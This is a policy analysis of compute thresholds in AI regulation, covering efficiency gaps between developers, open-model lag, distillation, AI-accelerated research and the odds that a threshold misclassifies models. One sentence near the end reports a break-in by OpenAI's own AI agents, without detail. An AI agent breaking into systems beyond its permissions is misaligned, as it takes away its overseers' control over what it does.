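The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be training for the public tests, deliberately or not. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. These comparisons also count from a closed model's release, but companies often have stronger models in-house, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

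*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the frontier. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so a lag of six months doesn't mean that open developers will need six months to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap depends on how much compute and talent the follower will have, and nobody can measure it in advance.

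Forecasts can look wrong quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But general benchmarks don't measure dangerous cyber skills, and Epoch AI's later figure for the cyber gap is still at the lower end of Amodei's range.

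A lag in capability also combines a lag in compute with a lag in efficiency. Suppose the frontier's training compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency grows 2.5-fold, so its effective compute grows tenfold. A model four months behind then has about 46% of the frontier's effective compute. If its developer used a tenth of the frontier's training compute, it must have got about 4.6 times as much effective compute from each FLOP as the leader did.

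Epoch AI's data show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about an eleventh as much. Six months of efficiency gains shared across developers would explain a factor of about 1.6, leaving a factor of about seven unexplained. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative and may be too high. If it isn't, either Moonshot is much more efficient than OpenAI or it benefited from compute that the figures leave out.

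### Distillation and hiring

Distillation would provide such compute. A developer only has to send a rival's model a great many prompts and train on the answers. If the rival's model shows its reasoning, the developer's model can learn from that too. Google has long complained about companies that do this to its models, according to *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, and American companies mainly suspect Chinese firms that release comparable models soon after them. There is little public evidence of who distilled which models, because a company can do it through ordinary paid access and has no reason to announce it.

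Distillation lets a follower catch up with the capability of a leader's model but teaches it very little about how the leader trained that model. The follower therefore has to copy again when the next model comes out, which fits the evidence that the lag has lasted for years. The leader can also make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning, or delay it by keeping the model in-house.

Hiring transfers know-how, since a researcher who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work. American companies spend heavily to recruit each other's senior researchers. Epoch AI discusses talent alongside distillation as a way for developers with little compute to keep up. However, nobody has matched researchers' moves with changes in their employers' efficiency.

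Leading closed developers often overtake one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier in October 2026 than any Gemini model since February. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. Leads in capability among these companies seem to last months. None of them discloses training compute for its newest models, so outsiders can't tell whether Google caught up by being more efficient or by using more chips.

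### What rivals can't easily copy

The clearest evidence of valuable secrets comes from an outside review of Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The removed material included estimates of the company's algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing it down, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

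Anthropic evidently thinks that a few written paragraphs would help its rivals significantly. They wouldn't if its lead rested entirely on tacit know-how, as Toyota's seems to have done. This suggests that part of any lead consists of facts a competitor could use once it knew them, and that the lead would shrink quickly after a leak. The cuts don't show how large the lead is, though, because companies tend to be cautious about disclosure and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

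Compute for experiments is harder to obtain than a competitor's secret methods. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If a realistic test of a new idea takes 10^24 FLOP (an invented figure), a company that can set aside 10^26 FLOP a year for research can test 100 ideas, while one with 10^25 can test ten. Even if their researchers are equally good, the company with more compute will find more methods that work.

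Small tests can't fully replace large ones, because some techniques help mainly in large models. Sanderson and colleagues identify mixture-of-experts as one such technique. It sped up training about sevenfold in a comparison at equal compute per token, but they estimate that it helps most above about 10^23 FLOP. Below that, the overhead of dividing the work between experts can outweigh the savings. A developer with little compute might try such a technique, get a worse model and drop it.

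Researchers disagree about how much progress depends on scale in this way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) allowed for methods that change how steeply performance improves with scale, found that the effect was negligible and left it out of its main estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the measured gains to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for how much text to use per parameter and to the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. It extrapolated to far larger models from experiments that took three days on eight older chips, so its totals depend heavily on the slopes measured at small scale.

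Even if the second team is right, the two steps are poor examples of lasting secrets, because their discoverers published them and the whole field adopted them. An advance that works only at large scale protects its discoverer's lead over rivals with fewer chips, who can't easily check or use it. Once the idea is public, the need for scale offers little protection against a rival with as many chips.

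Private data could give a more durable lead. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the likely sources of developers' advantages. For newer models, much of the valuable data is in RL environments, which are simulated tasks (such as repairing a program) with an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. A rival can't rebuild a company's collection of environments by reading a paper about it, although distillation can transfer some of the skills a model learned there. The larger lag of open models on private tests is consistent with a lead from private data, but developers publish too little about their data for anyone to measure the effect.

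Moggi (2026) argues more broadly in *The AI Regime* that such advantages accumulate and the leaders pull steadily away, because companies with more compute and data train better models, attract more users and learn more from them. The argument is mainly theoretical, and it does more to explain why the top companies have so much compute than to explain differences in capability per FLOP. The lag of open models has also stayed within a range of months so far.

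### AI that speeds up AI research

That could change if the best models help their own developers more than anyone else. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

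*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The effect of such an acceleration on efficiency can be estimated by assuming that the benchmark index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, fourfold from training compute and 2.5-fold from efficiency. If the index rises at 1.9 times its old pace, effective compute grows about 80-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency must grow about 20-fold, and a rival that continued to gain 2.5-fold a year would fall behind by another factor of eight every year. With METR's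 lower figure of 1.4, efficiency would grow about sixfold a year and the gap would widen by a factor of 2.5 each year.

The factor of eight is probably too high. Developers can train directly for tasks with clear answers, so benchmark scores may have risen faster than general ability. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may understate what its models could do, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Rivals are likely to improve too, since they have their own coding agents and can buy access to Anthropic's.

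Google DeepMind's experience is less clear. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. If AI speeds up some companies more than others, it will widen the gaps between them.

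Faster efficiency growth would widen the gaps between developers even if everyone sped up equally, as long as copying takes the same number of months. When efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer four months behind is about 1.4 times less efficient than the leader. If everyone's efficiency grew 20-fold a year, the same developer would be about 2.7 times less efficient. Followers would have to copy about three times as fast to keep the gap at 1.4.

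### How the economists' expectations hold up

Imitation is the best supported of the economists' explanations, at least for published methods, and it seems to work faster in AI than in manufacturing. If half of a typical advantage disappears in six months, the share left after a year (ρ) is 0.25, compared with usual estimates of 0.6 to 0.8 for factories. This rough figure is based mostly on DeepSeek, whose rivals could download its models.

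A gap can last even when ρ is low. If the leader's new methods make it 2.5 times as efficient each year and rivals have none of them at first, then with ρ at 0.25 the leader ends up about 3.4 times as efficient as its rivals. That is within the range of two to ten suggested by the direct comparisons of models.

| Expectation | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation closes gaps soon after publication | Strong: rivals matched DeepSeek in two to six months, though Meta may have taken longer | Training compute of closed models |
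| Tacit know-how keeps gaps open | Weak for published methods; unknown for secret ones | The gain from one technique at several companies |
| Experience gives a lasting lead | Mostly against: newcomers got close to the best open models in about six months | Each developer's past large training runs |
| Hiring spreads methods | Plausible but unmeasured | Researchers' moves, matched with efficiency before and after |
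| Better data keeps gaps open | Some: open models lag further on private tests | Spending on data and RL environments |
| Copying the whole recipe works better than copying parts | Untested: DeepSeek published most of its recipe at once | Which techniques each rival adopted, and when |
| Management and trust matter | Almost none | Efficiency before and after a change of leadership |

Most of these tests need the same missing measurement, a compute factor for each company's new models, calculated at regular intervals with one benchmark and one way of counting compute. Developers already calculate something close to it internally. Anthropic has begun to publish other indicators of its pace. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute.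 A regulator could not use these indicators to determine how much capability Anthropic gets from each FLOP, or whether its rivals get less.

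## How efficiency gaps turn into classification errors

A regulator needs only a rough idea of how much efficiency varies between models to estimate how often a compute threshold will misclassify them. It doesn't need to know any particular developer's efficiency.

Suppose a threshold T is set at the amount of training compute where the reference developer's models become worrying. A developer E times as efficient reaches the same capability with T ÷ E, so the threshold misses the models it trains with between T ÷ E and T. If E is below 1, the threshold instead covers models trained with between T and T ÷ E, which lack the worrying capability. If E is 10 and T is 10^26 FLOP, the missed range runs from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A company whose training runs grow fourfold a year would cross that range in about 20 months. If it releases a model every four months, it will release about five with the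 worrying capability before the law applies to any of its models.

### The odds for a single model

Efficiency varies a lot even among one company's models, so it is more realistic to treat each model's efficiency as a random draw. Let x be the distance between the threshold and a model's training compute C, in powers of ten:

x = log10(T ÷ C)

The threshold misses the model if log10(E) is greater than x. If log10(E) follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then:

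chance of a miss = 1 − Φ(x ÷ σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

One value for σ comes from the regression by Mertens and colleagues. After subtracting each company's average, they found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the main developers' models. Those percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so σ is log10(41) ÷ 2.56, or 0.63.

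A model trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP is half a power of ten below the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 0.5 by the standard deviation of 0.63 gives 0.79, and about 21 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the model has about a 21 percent chance of matching an average model trained at the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a full power of ten below, the chance is about 6 percent. The odds are symmetric, so a model trained with 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a 21 percent chance of being weaker than an average model at the threshold.

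The number of capable models a threshold misses also depends on how many models fall below it. In May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26. If the fifteen are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, their average chance of matching a typical model at 10^26 is about 24 percent, so the expected number that match it is three or four. On these figures, the American threshold misses about as many capable models as it covers.

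### Changing the assumptions

The 41-fold spread could be too large or too small. Errors in the compute figures inflate it, but it leaves out differences between companies, which a regulator also faces. The table repeats the calculation for other spreads, with the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

| 90–10 spread | Basis | Chance of a miss at 3.2 × 10^25 | Chance of a miss at 10^25 | Expected misses among 15 models |
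|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A cautious guess | 3% | 0.01% | 1.6 |
| 13 | Epoch AI's errors in inferring compute from scores | 12% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 41 | Models from the same company, in the regression | 21% | 6% | 3.5 |
| 100 | The same, plus the differences between companies | 26% | 10% | 4.1 |
| 186 | Models from the same company, on competition mathematics | 29% | 13% | 4.4 |

The real differences are probably closest to a 13-fold spread. A bell curve gives that spread if Epoch AI's inferred compute figures are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 41-fold spread would shrink to about 14 if half of its variance came from wrong compute figures and other noise. For a model at a tenth of the threshold, using 13 instead of 41 changes the odds of a miss about fivefold. The expected number of misses changes much less, because most misses are models just under the threshold, which have a fair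 chance of beating it even when the spread is small.

The assumed shape of the efficiency distribution affects the chance of a miss mainly for models trained far below the threshold. A bell curve has thin tails, so extreme cases are very rare. If efficiency follows a distribution with fatter tails but the same 41-fold spread (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the chance of a miss is 19 percent at a third of the threshold and 7 percent at a tenth, about the same as under the bell curve. At a hundredth of the threshold, it is 1.3 percent, compared with 0.07 percent under the bell curve. Distilled and highly specialised models are the kind that would produce fat tails, but nobody has enough data to say how fat they are.

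The calculation also assumes that models below the line are no more efficient on average than models at it, but developers with less compute have a stronger reason to use it well. Mertens and colleagues found that companies that train models ten times larger had a compute factor lower by 6.6, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. If models below the line are twice as efficient on average, the two chances of a miss rise from 21 to 38 percent and from 6 to 13 percent. If they are half as efficient, because the largest companies have the best researchers, the chances fall to 10 and 2 percent.

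Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it do more computation when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could lift a model below the threshold to the level of models above it, though a model of GPT-4's generation probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. If every model benefits equally, the odds that a model below the threshold matches those at it stay the same, although a given number of training FLOP then corresponds to more capability. But if the developer of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gets a gain this way worth five times its training compute, and developers at the threshold do not, its chance of matching them rises from 6 to 32 percent. A legal threshold that counted this computation would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained it.

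### Moving the line

A regulator who finds these odds too high can set the legal line below T, which catches some models that would have been missed but also covers some that should be exempt. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that setting the line too high makes the threshold "decorative".

Suppose a worrying capability appears at 10^26 FLOP in an average model, and the regulator wants a model just under the legal threshold to have at most a 5 percent chance of having that capability. The threshold then has to be about five times lower than 10^26 FLOP if the spread is 13, and about eleven times lower if the spread is 41. For a 1 percent chance, it has to be ten times lower with a spread of 13 and 29 times lower with a spread of 41.

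The European threshold, a tenth of the American one, is within that range. Using it to catch models as capable as a typical 10^26 model would mean covering CSIS's fifteen or so extra models. About three or four of these would be capable enough with a spread of 41, and two or three with a spread of 13. For each capable model caught, the threshold would therefore also cover between three and five less capable ones.

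Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let M be the expected harm from leaving a capable model unexamined, and S the cost of applying the duties to a harmless one. The regulator should keep lowering the line until a model just under it has a chance p of being capable, where:

p × M = (1 − p) × S, so p = S ÷ (S + M)

If missing a model is 20 times as bad as sweeping one in unnecessarily, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent, and the line belongs at one-fifth to one-eleventh of T. If the two errors are equally bad, p is one half and the line belongs at T. Nobody has measured M or S, but the formula shows why a law's duties and its threshold have to be set together. Heim and Koessler reach a similar rule without the algebra, arguing that stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold.

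They also describe three possible thresholds, based on 2024 figures. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered only models beyond the frontier at the time, and one of 10^25 covered those already at the frontier. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a large margin of safety but covered many more models. They suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in what developers do to a model after pretraining. That buffer would also cover much of the efficiency gap, but it would not fully cover both the gap and those improvements.

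### A separate line for each developer

If developers differ in efficiency, the regulator could in principle set a separate threshold for each at T ÷ E, so that more efficient companies would come under the law at lower levels of compute. Even if the regulator knew every company's average efficiency, this would solve only part of the problem, because it would remove the differences between companies but not those among one company's models. In the table above, the spread would fall from 100 to 41, and the chance of missing a model at a tenth of the threshold would fall from 10 to 6 percent.

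The regulator also wouldn't know the averages. Developers treat their efficiency as a trade secret, and outsiders' estimates of it differ by more than the gaps between developers. Heim and Koessler, who considered effective compute as a legal measure, note that checking it may require more access to proprietary information than checking training compute. Publishing it next to the raw compute figure could show competitors how much a company's methods had improved.

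An efficiency adjustment would also come too late, because a developer can calculate training compute before a run starts but learns how efficient the run was only by testing the finished model. Companies do forecast performance, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Once a regulator has a trustworthy test result, it no longer needs the compute figure, because multiplying FLOP by an efficiency estimated from test scores only restates those scores in different units.

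Adjusting thresholds for efficiency would also penalise companies for improving it. If a company spent $50 million on research that doubled its efficiency, its compute threshold would halve, while a rival that spent nothing would keep the higher one. The company would then have a reason to do less efficiency research, or to do badly on the tests the regulator uses to calculate its efficiency. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, although they think companies can use it internally to decide when their own safety checks are due. They write that it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers agreed on a standard way to measure it.

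### A rule on one input

A uniform threshold also gives developers another reason to use less compute, as the policy writer Dean Ball argued in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks more heavily once they hold a certain amount of capital, which distorts their choices, but companies generally want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so developers already want to get the same results with less of it.

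Any rule that bases a duty on how much of one input a firm uses gives the firm a reason to use less of that input and more of the others, which for AI means research, data and skilled staff. The amount of that input then becomes a less reliable guide to the output than it was when lawmakers drafted the rule. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to target it.

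For most developers, the law probably adds little incentive to save compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a company that halved its compute would save $35 million with or without a law. If the legal duties cost $1 million (an invented figure), they would add about 3 percent to that incentive. The incentive is larger for a company that plans to train a model slightly above the threshold, because a small saving in compute would remove all the legal duties. So the effect should be strongest just below the threshold, where missed models are already most common.

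Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction doesn't help with classification, because a more efficient model below the compute threshold is just as capable whatever its developer's motives were.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of capability but argue that it doesn't have to be a good one. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, the threshold is only a first stage that selects models for reporting and testing, and developers should be able to drop any precautions that the tests show to be unnecessary. The general principle is that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, with burdensome, lasting ones reserved for precise measures.

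Other areas of law also use thresholds to decide when a closer assessment is needed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which studies a contaminant's ecological risks thoroughly only if its concentration exceeds a set level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

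Covering a model that lawmakers didn't mean to cover does little harm if the first stage of regulation imposes only a light burden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about rules that only require companies to register a model or report on it. The government learns much more about what companies are building, and at worst some of them do more paperwork than lawmakers intended. The argument is weaker for rules that restrict how companies may release a model, which the paper says would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The paper adds that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

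The alternative is to test every model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, objects that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no such risk, at a cost many start-ups couldn't bear. By the odds above, with a spread of 41, about one in five models trained with a third of the threshold compute would be as capable as an average model at the threshold. At a tenth of the threshold it would be one in 18, and at a hundredth about one in 1,400, or one in 75 if the tails are fat. Testing is worthwhile for some distance below the threshold, but the cost of finding each capable model soon becomes very high.

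This defence works much better for models the threshold wrongly includes than for those it misses, which never reach the second stage. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models below its threshold, but someone still has to notice them. Defending the filter therefore also requires an argument that the models it misses are not the most worrying ones.

### Who reaches a new danger first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examine who benefits when better algorithms or better chips make training cheaper. They combine both kinds of improvement into the performance a developer gets per dollar, which is a broader measure than capability per FLOP. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

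Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives everyone, including the biggest spender, more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a smaller one and an individual. When training becomes cheap enough, the large company is the first to build a model with some dangerous capability. By the time the smaller company can build one, the large company has built something more powerful. The individual gets there last. If new dangers appear in this order, a threshold that covers only the largest spenders covers the right companies when each danger first appears.

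The simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all have equal access to better methods and that nobody can use anyone else's models. The second assumption is the one that matters for efficiency gaps. A smaller developer matches a larger one when:

smaller developer's efficiency ÷ larger developer's efficiency ≥ larger developer's compute ÷ smaller developer's compute

Suppose the larger developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and the smaller one with 10^25. If they are equally efficient and both increase their effective compute 2.5-fold a year, the smaller developer will reach the larger one's present level in about five years, when the larger one will still have a hundred times its effective compute. If the smaller developer is ten times as efficient, it will take about two and a half years. If it is a hundred times as efficient, the two are already level. The larger developer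 therefore reaches new capabilities first as long as its compute advantage exceeds the smaller developer's efficiency advantage.

Pilz and colleagues relax their assumption of equal access and conclude that unequal access favours the leaders. Rich companies can hire the best researchers, keep their methods secret and design their own chips, so they should also be more efficient. This would make the threshold work better than the odds above suggest. Some later evidence points the other way, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matching OpenAI's GPT-5 with an estimated eleventh of its compute.

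A danger can come from whichever smaller developer does best, and small developers outnumber large ones. With a spread of 41, the most efficient of fifteen models would on average be about twelve times as efficient as a typical one, enough for a model at a tenth of the threshold to match a typical model at the threshold. With a spread of 13, it would be nearly six times as efficient, which is not enough. So the argument from Pilz and colleagues is solid for developers with a hundredth of the leaders' compute but shaky for those with a tenth.

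They make two other qualifications. The first is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling, which lets smaller developers catch up. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so developers with more compute have had little left to gain. A dangerous ability might have a similar ceiling. If a model can already give a complete and correct recipe for a weapon, a better model adds little to the danger. The second is that specialised models can be risky with very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could in principle help someone design a weapon.

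Even when the largest spenders do reach a dangerous capability first, a threshold protects only temporarily. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes a "critical period" that governments could use to prepare defences before others can reproduce a new capability. Judging by the lag of open-weight models, this period may last less than a year. A threshold then serves mainly as an early warning, which is useful only if testing reveals the danger of the first such model, the developer reports it and the government acts within months.

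### What the critics need to be true

Hooker thinks that current compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Policymakers have never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and scientists are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Fixed thresholds suit quantities whose distribution is stable, such as birth weight, but the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. She argues that better data and training methods now let small models beat much larger ones.

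Hooker's examples compare models by parameter count, but the thresholds use training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta used about 15 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 also came out seven months later, so part of the remaining gap is drift. Hooker also reports that the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. This, too, mostly shows that the whole field improved, which is a reason to update a threshold but not necessarily to drop it.

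The criticism is stronger for models close to the threshold. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all their models and 45 percent among the main developers' models, even though the models at the 95th percentile of compute used over 1,300 times as much as those at the 5th. Compute must explain less of the variation in the narrower range from a tenth of a threshold to ten times the threshold. A threshold can separate a start-up's model from GPT-5 and still be poor at sorting models within a factor of three of it. Defenders of thresholds mostly have the first task in mind, while Hooker is concerned with the second.

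Hooker also disagrees with Heim and Koessler about what the law is for. Hooker emphasises harms that models already cause, such as toxic text and leaks of private data. These occur in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and no choice of threshold would help much with them. Heim and Koessler agree that these harms need other rules, and say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation shouldn't depend on compute, but they criticise Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what thresholds can and should do. Hooker's conclusion follows if lawmakers expect a threshold to measure risk, but it is too strong if the threshold only selects large general-purpose models for testing.

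Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover perhaps the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. A percentile of compute alone would misclassify efficient models, as a fixed threshold does. Only the other measures in the index could correct for efficiency, so her proposal depends on regulators being able to measure capability well.

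Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) repeats much of Hooker's case in a form meant for policymakers, and warns that thresholds could draw safety staff away from present-day risks. Cohere develops language models, and Hooker ran its research lab at the time. Cohere also made two of the smaller models she praises for beating larger ones, Command R and Aya 23. A company that competes on efficiency would benefit from rules that don't count compute, though that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

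Ball objects to both options regulators will have as the field improves. They can keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, but smaller companies will then soon reach the same capabilities without any regulatory duties. Or they can leave it at 10^26 FLOP and end up regulating much of the industry. He thinks the first option adds little safety, because the largest companies already test their models, and the second is too expensive given how little harm advanced AI had done by 2024.

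The defenders reject a premise in each half of this dilemma. The first half holds only if the large companies would test as thoroughly, and report the results as openly, without a law. The second holds only if the duties are heavy. If they amount to registration and a few tests, covering more companies costs less, and the threshold can stay low for longer. In Hyperdimensional, Ball himself supports keeping reporting requirements for models trained with frontier amounts of compute, a position close to the first stage of Heim and Koessler's filter. He disagrees with them about whether crossing the threshold should lead to anything more than a report.

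## Models and incidents that fell on the wrong side of the line

By the end of 2026, there were real cases to consider alongside those estimated odds. Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models had used less compute than the American states' threshold. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report a break-in by its own agents. Both cases are relevant to a dispute over whether to lower the American threshold to Europe's 10^25 FLOP.

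### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them "considerably less", and that these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He gave no totals for individual models. He thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers but can't see their numbers. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, the statement covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it describes roughly the same total that Californian law counts.

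This is the best public evidence so far of models the thresholds missed, because most other compute figures for closed models are outsiders' guesses. But it is the company's own unaudited statement, and it makes Anthropic look good as it has been preparing to go public.

McCandlish said "most," so the strongest models could still be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI companies' compute from public information, pointed out in the same forum thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's two top models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the earlier Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, are the most likely to have stayed below it.

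The legal effect depends on whether Nesov is right. If Fable crossed the threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer in California and has to follow a published safety framework and send the state summaries of its internal risks. It doesn't have to produce the state's transparency report for an Opus model below the threshold, because the report is required only for new frontier models. If no Claude model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

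The statement doesn't prove that Anthropic has an efficiency advantage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, also below the line. If that speculative figure is about right, at least two leading companies were making frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which could be a sign of shared progress. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5, as Nesov suspects. In that case, European rules would add Mythos 5's compute to Opus 4.8's total, but the American states' rules would not.

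Even so, the disclosure suggests that a miss is more likely than the basic calculation implies. That calculation assumed that models below the threshold are, on average, no more efficient than models at it. If models a third of the way to the threshold are advancing the frontier, it may be more accurate to assume that they are twice as efficient, which raises the chance of a miss from 21 percent to 38 percent.

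Outsiders had not predicted this. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of its Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he cut his guess to roughly a quarter of that. He now supposes that Anthropic used half as many chips as he had assumed and ran them at a higher precision, which halves the number of operations each chip performs per second.

His correction also shows a weakness in the unit, because American law counts operations without regard to their precision. Two developers could run the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two, or by about 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Nesov's figures. The developer using lower-precision arithmetic would be more likely to cross the threshold, even if its model were no better.

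### What lies above each line

CSIS's May 2026 count remains the most useful. It includes three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26, for a minimum of about eighteen above the European threshold.

The three models above the American line came from xAI and OpenAI, although Scott Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had expected more companies by then. In October 2025 they wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only a few models exceeded the threshold but that other major developers would probably cross it soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The largest runs did grow, but McCandlish's statement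 suggests that they were not typical of the frontier.

The models with public estimates show who trains at each scale:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | Developer's published figures | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | Yes | No |
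| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 series | Anthropic | about 7.5 × 10^25 | Implied by Nesov's revised guess | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | about 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | Implied by Epoch AI's chip estimates | Yes | Probably |

Both thresholds put some pairs of models in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the compute of the European threshold and DeepSeek-V3 used a third of it, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4.5, but on these figures only GPT-4.5 is above the American threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but only GPT-5 is above the European threshold.

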